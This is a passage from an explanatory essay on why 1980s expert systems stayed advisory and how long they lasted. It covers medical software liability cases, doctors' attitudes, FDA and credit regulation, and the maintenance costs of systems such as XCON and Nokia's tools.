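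The most revealing of their cases for advisory systems is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, from 2023. A heart-screening program classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The doctors followed its output, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, based on the allegation that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer independently. But it dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence made doctors responsible for the final decision. The developer also didn't count as a healthcare provider under state law.

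An advisory role can protect a developer from liability, as writers in the 1980s expected, but it doesn't always. In other cases, courts have allowed negligence claims against developers.

In the New Jersey case *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, a patient's husband claimed that a computer program had endorsed a dangerous combination of weight-loss drugs. He sued both the doctor who prescribed them and the company that supplied the program. The trial court rejected his medical expert for knowing too little about software. In March 2018 an appeals court reversed that ruling, because a doctor can judge whether a drug combination is suitable without knowing how a program selected it. Weiss points out in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (2018) that the appeals court did not decide what standard of care a program has to meet.

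Weiss also raises the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company fulfils its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. If a program told the doctor to read the drugs' labels, its supplier might argue that it had done enough. Nobody yet knew whether a court would accept that argument.

Liability could have had an effect in the 1980s despite the lack of court cases. Few systems were in use to cause injuries, parties may have settled some disputes privately, and a hospital's lawyers can block a project without any lawsuit. But the claim that liability held expert systems back needs evidence that people at the time were worried about it.

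### What doctors expected

There is some direct evidence about doctors. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 of them about computer consultation systems. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 61 were other Stanford faculty and local doctors. The doctors rated 17 possible effects on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative number meant that the effect was likely and a positive one that it was unlikely. Six of the average ratings were:

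| Expected effect | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| More government control of doctors' practices | −0.26 |
| Patients blaming the system for errors in treatment | −0.23 |
| Higher cost of care | −0.14 |
| Serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice | +0.32 |
| A threat to the doctor's self-image | +0.32 |
| Less efficient use of the doctor's time | +1.05 |

On average, the doctors thought serious legal and ethical problems were slightly unlikely, but they considered only four other effects more likely. Their opinions varied enough that a fair number must have expected such problems.

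The doctors also rated 15 possible requirements for a system, this time with positive numbers for important ones. They rated the ability to explain advice highest, at 1.42, followed by availability at any time and place, at 1.14. They didn't insist on perfection, rating "never make an error in treatment planning" at −0.25. They most firmly rejected making a system the standard for acceptable medical practice, at −0.80. Such a standard would have made ignoring a program legally riskier, but doctors could also have disliked it because they valued their own judgement.

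The doctors more readily accepted computers that helped them than computers that took over their traditional work. This preference could have kept systems advisory even if nobody had ever sued a doctor. Surgeons accepted fewer uses of computers than other doctors did.

The survey has several weaknesses as evidence about liability. Over half the doctors had chosen to take a course on the subject, and only 41% of the others who received the questionnaire returned it. The legal question also covered ethical problems, so the answers don't measure fear of lawsuits alone. The doctors were mostly considering systems that would advise them, and they might have worried much more about the legal consequences of a program that treated patients by itself.

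Their expectations also poorly predicted what using a real system would be like. They considered wasting their time the least likely effect, yet MYCIN's builders gave the time a consultation took as one of the reasons for not installing it.

### Competent human intervention

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device is broad enough to include software. Without exemptions, every such program would have needed registration, manufacturing controls and review before sale. According to an FDA workshop summary (1996), one official thought this would be a "tremendous burden" on the agency and the medical community.

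In 1987 the agency drafted a policy that exempted many programs. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, list four exempt groups:

- general-purpose products
- programs that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice
- programs for teaching and non-clinical research
- programs that gave an opportunity for competent human intervention

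Makers of exempt programs did not have to register with the FDA, list their products or notify the agency before selling them. They did have to notify it about programs that excluded competent human intervention. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the FDA's condition that this intervention come "before any impact on human health occurs". A doctor using clinical judgement to check the output would count.

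The FDA's policy rewarded advisory design. A company could sell a program that calculated drug doses without notifying the FDA if the program displayed each dose for a doctor to approve. If the program sent the dose straight to an infusion pump, the company had to go through the agency first, even if both versions used the same rules and had the same error rate.

The FDA's draft exemption came too late to explain why the best-known medical systems stayed advisory. Work on MYCIN had ended in 1978, and doctors were already signing PUFF's reports in 1979 and ONCOCIN's notes in 1981. Developers could have worried about the 1976 device law, but they couldn't have designed their programs to fit an exemption that didn't yet exist. The FDA was more likely approving an arrangement that was already common, and its approval gave later companies a reason to keep it.

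LDS Hospital's own staff wrote its ventilator program, so the exemption for practitioners' own programs might have given the hospital more freedom than a company had. The hospital still had people adjust the ventilator themselves. This doesn't settle whether regulation kept the program advisory, because connecting it to a ventilator might have made it part of a device that the FDA regulated anyway.

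The FDA never finalized the policy. A second draft in 1989 restated the first and guided the agency's work for almost 20 years, according to Watson and colleagues. But at the 1996 workshop, the official said no software policy existed, only a "draft" that had been around for several years. Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps* reports that regulators eventually dropped the 1989 attempt because a single policy for such varied and fast-changing software had become impractical.

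Even in the 1990s, human review did not always satisfy the FDA. An FDA reviewer of programs that interpreted heart tracings told the workshop that he would worry less about a program's accuracy if a suitable doctor checked its output. But general clinicians used these programs, so the agency still routinely requested performance figures for each possible interpretation. In 1995 it approved the first two computer systems for examining cervical smears, but only for rechecking slides that people had already judged normal.

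### The rule in 2026

In December 2016, Congress put a more detailed version of the exemption into law with the 21st Century Cures Act. Decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or provides recommendations about them.
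4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. A list of treatment options can satisfy the third condition, but a specific directive normally can't. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that recommends just that option, as long as the program meets the other conditions.

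One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did. MYCIN also got its facts from a doctor rather than an instrument, and its WHY command displayed the rules it was using, so the FDA might well not regulate some of MYCIN's consultations.

A system that advises on meningitis would have more difficulty qualifying for the FDA's exemption. The FDA excludes critical, time-sensitive decisions because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the system's reasoning. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse when people have to act urgently.

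The ventilator program at LDS Hospital would probably count as a medical device today because it gave instructions rather than options, and did so in intensive care using repeated measurements. Under the 1987 draft, it might have been exempt because a staff member could refuse to change the ventilator settings. Under the current rule, that person must also have the time and information to judge the advice.

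Explicit rules help a program qualify for the exemption from medical device requirements. A doctor could read MYCIN's rules and disagree with one. *Genetic database software as medical devices* reports the concern that increasingly opaque algorithms are eroding the exemption, because a reviewer can't meaningfully second-guess them. A program that doesn't qualify is still legal if its maker meets the requirements for a medical device, which may include showing that the program is safe and effective.

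### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had legal duties too, but these did not favour human decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress extended in 1976, bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex. It also entitles applicants who are refused credit to know the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low.

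A lender can meet this duty whether a person or a program makes the decision, and explicit rules may make it easier. In the example of the invented bank, the bank can tell an applicant who fails Rule 1 that the reason was a missed payment in March. A lender that uses a statistical score has to work out which factors lowered it.

Regulation B's duty to give reasons usually didn't cover the decisions that American Express handed to Authorizer's Assistant (AA), because the regulation excludes most refusals to authorise a purchase on an existing account at the point of sale. Exceptions include refusals that amount to closing the account. If AA had declined the $5,000 rug purchase but left the account unchanged, the company would not normally have owed the cardholder a written explanation, though the ban on discrimination would still have applied.

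The Credit Assistant could, however, recommend cancelling a card. The company would generally have had to give reasons if it cancelled a card because a model predicted trouble, but not if the cardholder was already behind on payments.

AA's authority is therefore consistent with the liability explanation, since its decisions carried a fairly light legal duty. But its mistakes also did little harm compared with medical ones. Damages in court tend to rise with the harm done, so legal exposure and the harm from a mistake usually rise together. It is hard to find a case where one was high and the other low.

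### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval

Licensing law restricted some medical programs more directly than liability did. Weiss notes that the patient in the New Jersey case couldn't have obtained either drug without a doctor's prescription, whatever the program recommended. The same was true of MYCIN's antibiotics, and a company's insurance against lawsuits would not have given the program the right to prescribe them.

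Professional ethics also gave a reason to keep medical systems advisory. In a later textbook chapter, *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014) argue that software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision, because trained people remain, "so far", best able to care for others. That reason depends on how good the programs are, and it would apply even if nobody could sue.

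The law can also let a system do more than advise. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review: a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The system therefore drafts prescriptions at first and later issues them itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months without endorsing the technology. Patients who are physically harmed can still sue under any law that the agreement doesn't waive, so Utah let the system decide without generally protecting the company from liability. The state also reduced the risk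 by limiting the system to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

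## What it took to connect a system and keep it running

Even if Utah lets a program prescribe, the program still needs a way to get the patient's details and deliver its answer. Expert systems in the 1980s had the same needs. Besides the rules, an owner needed access to data, a place for the system in people's working routine, a suitable computer, staff who could change the rules, and a department that would keep maintaining it. Polit thought maintenance was perhaps the most important step in an expert system project and probably the most expensive.

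### Getting data in and answers used

MYCIN's builders never linked it to the laboratory's computers, so doctors would have had to retype results. Projects that succeeded usually had to solve this problem. *Evolutionary Steps in Expert Systems Projects* (1995) follows two of them, one at General Electric Motors and one at IBM, and lists understanding and controlling the data as an important step, along with secure funding, a team with mixed skills and broad user involvement.

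A system can have its data and still be awkward to use. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, describe eight expert systems they helped develop at Nokia from 1986 onwards. One of them, DXCON, did for telephone exchanges roughly what XCON did for computers, working out where racks, plug-in units and cables should go. It ran on an ordinary PC and kept its data in a commercial database. The database was large and its structure was complicated, so some operations took about half an hour even after several rounds of improvement. Nokia's staff still configured several hundred deliveries with DXCON, mostly by modifying the finished design of an earlier exchange.

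CabCon, which designed cables, had rules that could not produce enough different kinds of cable, so engineers often needed to correct its proposals. Making those corrections was clumsy because the system had no graphical interface. CabCon stayed in limited, mostly experimental use until 1996.

A system could gain routine use by leaving more decisions to its users than its developers had first intended. Nokia Planner was a tool for managing projects. Its developers set out to automate planning, but after the first prototype they concentrated on displaying the plan so that people could change it easily. The finished tool could still schedule tasks automatically, but most users moved them by hand because this gave them more flexibility.

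Bikson and Eveland, in *Integrating New Tools into Information Work*, argue that how an organisation introduces a tool strongly predicts what people will do with it, while the tool's performance in a laboratory or a vendor's demonstration seldom predicts its performance elsewhere. They expect more trouble when the organisation has to do all the adjusting and the tool is left unchanged. PUFF's team adapted the program by rewriting it for the hospital's own computer.

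### XCON's ten thousand rules

XCON had its data and its place in Digital's plants by the end of its first year there. The cost of keeping its knowledge up to date then grew with the program:

| Date | Rules in XCON |
| --- | --- |
| 1980, on delivery to Digital | about 750 |
| About a year later | about 1,000 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| 1989 | over 10,000 |

The first three figures come from Polit, and the fourth from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). The last comes from Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992), who cite *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, the retrospective by Digital's own team.

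Much of the work came from new products, because each new option needed a description and often new rules. Digital was also extending XCON to more machines. Soloway and colleagues report that about half the rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is about 3,100 changes a year, or 12 every working day.

XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it was getting harder to change. One likely reason is R1's convention of applying the more specific rule first, which had made exceptions easy to add. Suppose a general rule puts a disk drive in any cabinet with room for it, and an exception puts heavy drives at the bottom:

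1. The exception has all the general rule's conditions plus one about weight, so it goes first and heavy drives end up at the bottom.
2. Digital brings out a cabinet that can't supply power to disk drives. Someone adds a condition to the general rule, so that it applies only to cabinets with the right power supply.
3. The exception lacks this new condition, so it no longer matches everything that the general rule does. Nothing now guarantees that it goes first, and a heavy drive may end up at the top.

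This invented example shows how a sensible change to one rule can stop an unchanged rule from working properly. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs, far too many to check by hand.

Digital's remedy was RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier, and its staff began writing XCON's successor in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while that work was unfinished, so their paper can't show how much effort it eventually saved. RIME was a way to manage a very large set of rules, and the set kept growing, as the 1989 count shows.

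The constant changes also gave Digital a reason to keep checking at least a sample of XCON's output, because the previous year's error rate had been measured on an earlier version of the program.

### The people who changed the rules

Digital formed a group to take over XCON, made up mostly of ordinary engineers who were not chosen for their knowledge of AI. None knew OPS-4, the language the program was written in. They needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could maintain XCON by themselves. To avoid repeating the experience, Digital later set up a training programme with 14 weeks of classes, then a nine-month apprenticeship at a university or in one of the company's AI groups. Replacing a trained maintainer would therefore have taken about a year.

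The 12 people in the first year's group looked after about 1,000 rules. If each later rule change took one person two days, including testing, 3,100 changes would take 6,200 working days, or about 28 people's time for a year. At $100,000 per person, that would cost $2.8 million. Both assumptions are guesses, but even twice that cost would have been modest beside the $25 million a year that Time said XCON saved.

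Few companies could spread such a cost over as much business as Digital. The cost of maintenance depends mainly on how fast the subject changes, and hardly at all on how many cases the program handles. A manufacturer with equally changeable products and a tenth of Digital's sales might have saved $2.5 million a year, less than the estimated $2.8 million it would have spent on maintenance. XCON was also unusually large. Doorenbos and colleagues knew of no other system in practical use with more than 10,000 rules, and most systems of this type had only hundreds. Smaller systems needed fewer maintainers, but that could make them more vulnerable, because one person's departure could leave a system with no maintainer.

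Digital also had to settle which department was responsible. After XCON's success, several groups started expert systems independently and competed for the few people who could build them. One group of four specialists was supposed to fund itself after two years by working for other departments. Polit thought this arrangement favoured short projects with quick results over work that might have served many systems. Digital eventually created a central organisation, the AI Technology Center, with a committee to coordinate projects. Polit was among those who had pressed for the reorganisation, so his account favours it.

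### XSEL and the sales force

XSEL, the program that helped Digital's salespeople draw up orders, used the same technology as the company's XCON, and Carnegie-Mellon did the early design of both. Digital had to train a second set of maintainers for XSEL because XCON's had no time to spare.

XCON and XSEL had very different users. Orders reached the plants regardless of what anyone thought of XCON, and configuring them by hand was already a bottleneck. XSEL was useful only if a salesperson chose to use it while preparing an order, and much of the benefit then went to other people. A complete and accurate order saved the plant trouble several weeks later, but a salesperson with a customer waiting might reasonably have preferred to write down the parts and let XCON or a technical editor correct the order.

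Digital tried to overcome this by involving salespeople in the design. Enid Mumford, a researcher who had long argued for that approach, and Bruce MacDonald described the effort in a 1989 book, *XSEL's Progress*. The synopsis at the bookseller Powell's emphasizes the success of involving users, and one chapter covers the system's acceptance in the United States. This is some evidence that American salespeople accepted XSEL, but it comes from advocates of the method, and the synopsis doesn't give the proportion of the sales force that used the system.

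Acceptance of XSEL in one country did not automatically carry over to others. The book has two chapters on planning for XSEL in Europe, one on the British sales offices and one on a European pilot. Digital was still working out how to introduce the system there several years after McDermott published a description of it in 1982. Much of that effort evidently went into organisation rather than the system's rules.

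The insurers Lutheran Brotherhood, National Mutual, Prudential and Sun Alliance had a similar problem on a larger scale when they tried to get more than 5,000 salespeople to use Profiling, an expert system that supported sales. *Knowledge Workers and Radically New Technology* compares the four attempts and concludes that managers had to combine several actions, keep up the project's momentum and consider who in the organisation stood to gain or lose power. An expert system that sends its answer to a valve or a mainframe avoids nearly all of this work, though someone still has to build the connection.

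### From Lisp workstations to the company's own computers

Many early systems ran on Lisp workstations, which were excellent for developing AI programs but expensive and separate from the computers that held company records. In 1987, Butler Cox still listed the integration of expert systems with mainstream data processing among future developments.

*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter article from Cutter Information Corp., put Lisp workstations at 20% of the hardware used mainly for expert systems. PCs running DOS also had 20%, and IBM mainframes, Digital's computers and machines running Unix had 15% each. Most of the Lisp workstations dated from before 1989, and Cutter expected their use to decline steadily.

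Suppliers sold about 237 copies of mainframe software for building expert systems in 1989, up from 175 the year before, and revenue doubled to about $22 million. The newsletter declared that "in 1989, mainframe tools triumphed", although the increase in copies sold was fairly small and the newsletter had predicted sales of 400. Many companies bought one or two copies for the mainframe and a larger number of compatible copies for PCs. Their programmers could learn the software and test a system cheaply on PCs before the company paid to put it on the mainframe, where many people could use it at once.

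These figures are rough, because the newsletter got them mostly from suppliers and adjusted them until they looked consistent. It admitted that no specific number was likely to be correct. Still, other evidence shows the same trend. Senator describes how general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo overtook the specialised machines because they had far more customers and cost much less. American Express also eventually moved the Authorizer's Assistant to an ordinary IBM computer.

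Nokia's RFT, which helped engineers design radio circuits, never reached many users, partly because Lisp tied it to an expensive workstation. Its developers rewrote the graphical interface in C++ for Windows, and engineers were still using the new interface in 2002. Nokia's NICAD, a program for designing industrial plants, also began on a Lisp machine. Its developers moved it to C and Sun workstations, and later versions ran on Windows.

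Moving a system cost money and required someone who understood the old version. But the company could then use its existing computers and operators, and the program was nearer to the data. Senator gives the example of an airline reservation that several employees handle over several days. The database links their work, so an expert system can contribute only if it works closely with the database.

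Companies also stopped treating expert systems as a separate kind of software. Oracle and other database suppliers added rule processing to their products. A bank that used such a feature to screen transactions would have applied explicit rules much as an expert system did, but it might not have reported having one.

### Two-thirds of the catalogue

The best evidence on how long expert systems lasted comes from Gill. He used a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications to track down an important group of them by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, most of these systems had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

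Gill blamed managerial problems, including changes in organisations' priorities, rather than technical or economic failure. In Nurminen and colleagues' summary of his study, companies needed to understand the task, fit the system into their business and computing plans, manage the developers and deal with users' concerns. They also needed to recognise the legal implications, so liability was one issue among several.

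A manager could sensibly drop a system that worked and paid for itself if its developer left. Suppose a program saves $50,000 a year and its developer keeps it current in one day a week. If the developer leaves and the replacement needs a year's training, as at Digital, and costs $100,000 in that time, the company has to spend two years' savings to get back to where it was. By then the replacement may have left too. Gill would presumably count this as a failure to retain developers, but the cause could equally be called economic, so managerial and economic causes are harder to separate than they seem.

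Other explanations put more weight on the technology. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow and expensive work of turning experts' knowledge into rules, prevented people from building and maintaining sufficiently comprehensive systems. This is partly compatible with Gill's finding. The bottleneck stopped many systems from being finished, so they never entered his catalogue. It also made managerial problems worse, since a developer's departure would matter less if anyone could update the rules.

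A system could be hard to check and maintain even when its developers didn't have to get most of the knowledge from experts. A Finnish bank used MATIAS to analyse applications for farm loans, which came under complicated rules on state subsidies. Most of the knowledge was already written down in policies and regulations, but MATIAS still needed a few thousand rules, and its developers had the usual trouble checking and maintaining them.

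Researchers also disagree about how much management support mattered. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont that found no clear effect. A comparison of three successes and three failures, mainly in engineering, found that management support did matter. The size of the systems may explain the difference. Most of DuPont's were very small and built by one person, who could probably keep a program going without asking for a budget.

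### Systems that failed and systems that lost their purpose

A count of abandoned systems mixes programs that did their job badly with programs whose job disappeared. Four cases show the difference:

| System | Task | What happened | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Trial use ended in 1996 | Its designs were too limited and hard to correct |
| RFT's design rules | Designing radio circuits | Never came into wide use | The rules were inflexible and hard to update |
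| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Nokia used it until about 1997 | The fixed exchange business became less important |
| X-MATE | Assessing mortgage applicants | The lender never used it | The lender was restructuring |

CabCon and the RFT rules failed at their tasks. DXCON was slow, but it went out of use because Nokia had fewer exchanges to configure. Its seven years of use count in its favour. X-MATE was dropped before anyone could learn how well it would have worked. If a study recorded only whether each system was still running, all four would look the same.

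Some systems also survived because a new owner took them over. NICAD passed to a separate company in 1989, and Nokia Planner in 1992. Selling the software to others gave both systems income that did not depend on one department's priorities.

Survival can be equally hard to interpret. Nurminen and colleagues list five of their eight systems as still going in some form, two of them with a question mark. But RFT survived only as a graphical interface, without the rules that were supposed to design circuits. It probably shouldn't be counted as a working expert system, though it would count as a surviving product.

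### What the success stories leave out

British companies seem to have made very little use of expert systems even in the 1990s, judging by a survey of UK organisations in *The use of expert systems in business transformation* (Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney, 1997). Companies that had them often used them for mundane tasks. The 12 senior managers interviewed after the survey generally feared that British firms could lose ground by neglecting the technology. But many of the systems may not have been worth maintaining, so the firms weren't necessarily wrong to avoid them.

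The American trade newsletter gives a more positive picture. At the start of 1990 it counted several hundred medium to large systems in operation and several thousand smaller ones. Those numbers and the British survey cover different countries and years, so both could be right. Unlike the survey, the newsletter drew on suppliers, who have a reason to report that customers use their products. It also reported that many suppliers had become reluctant to share figures after a bad year. Its earlier estimates usually proved a little high when better information became available.

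Published cases create a similar bias. A company is more likely to describe a system when it has just started working than when it stops five years later. Gill reduced this bias by following up on the systems in the catalogue, but he could not follow up on projects that were never listed. Suppose companies begin 300 projects and 60 appear in a catalogue. If 20 of those 60 and none of the others are still in use five years later, the survival rate is a third for the catalogued systems but less than 7% for all projects.

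The catalogue can also undercount the systems that survived. A lender that has found a reliable way to identify bad borrowers has little reason to tell its competitors, and Kingston found many British companies unwilling to admit using expert systems. If another 30 of the 300 projects went into use unreported and half of those survived, the true total would be 35 systems, almost twice as many as the catalogue could show.
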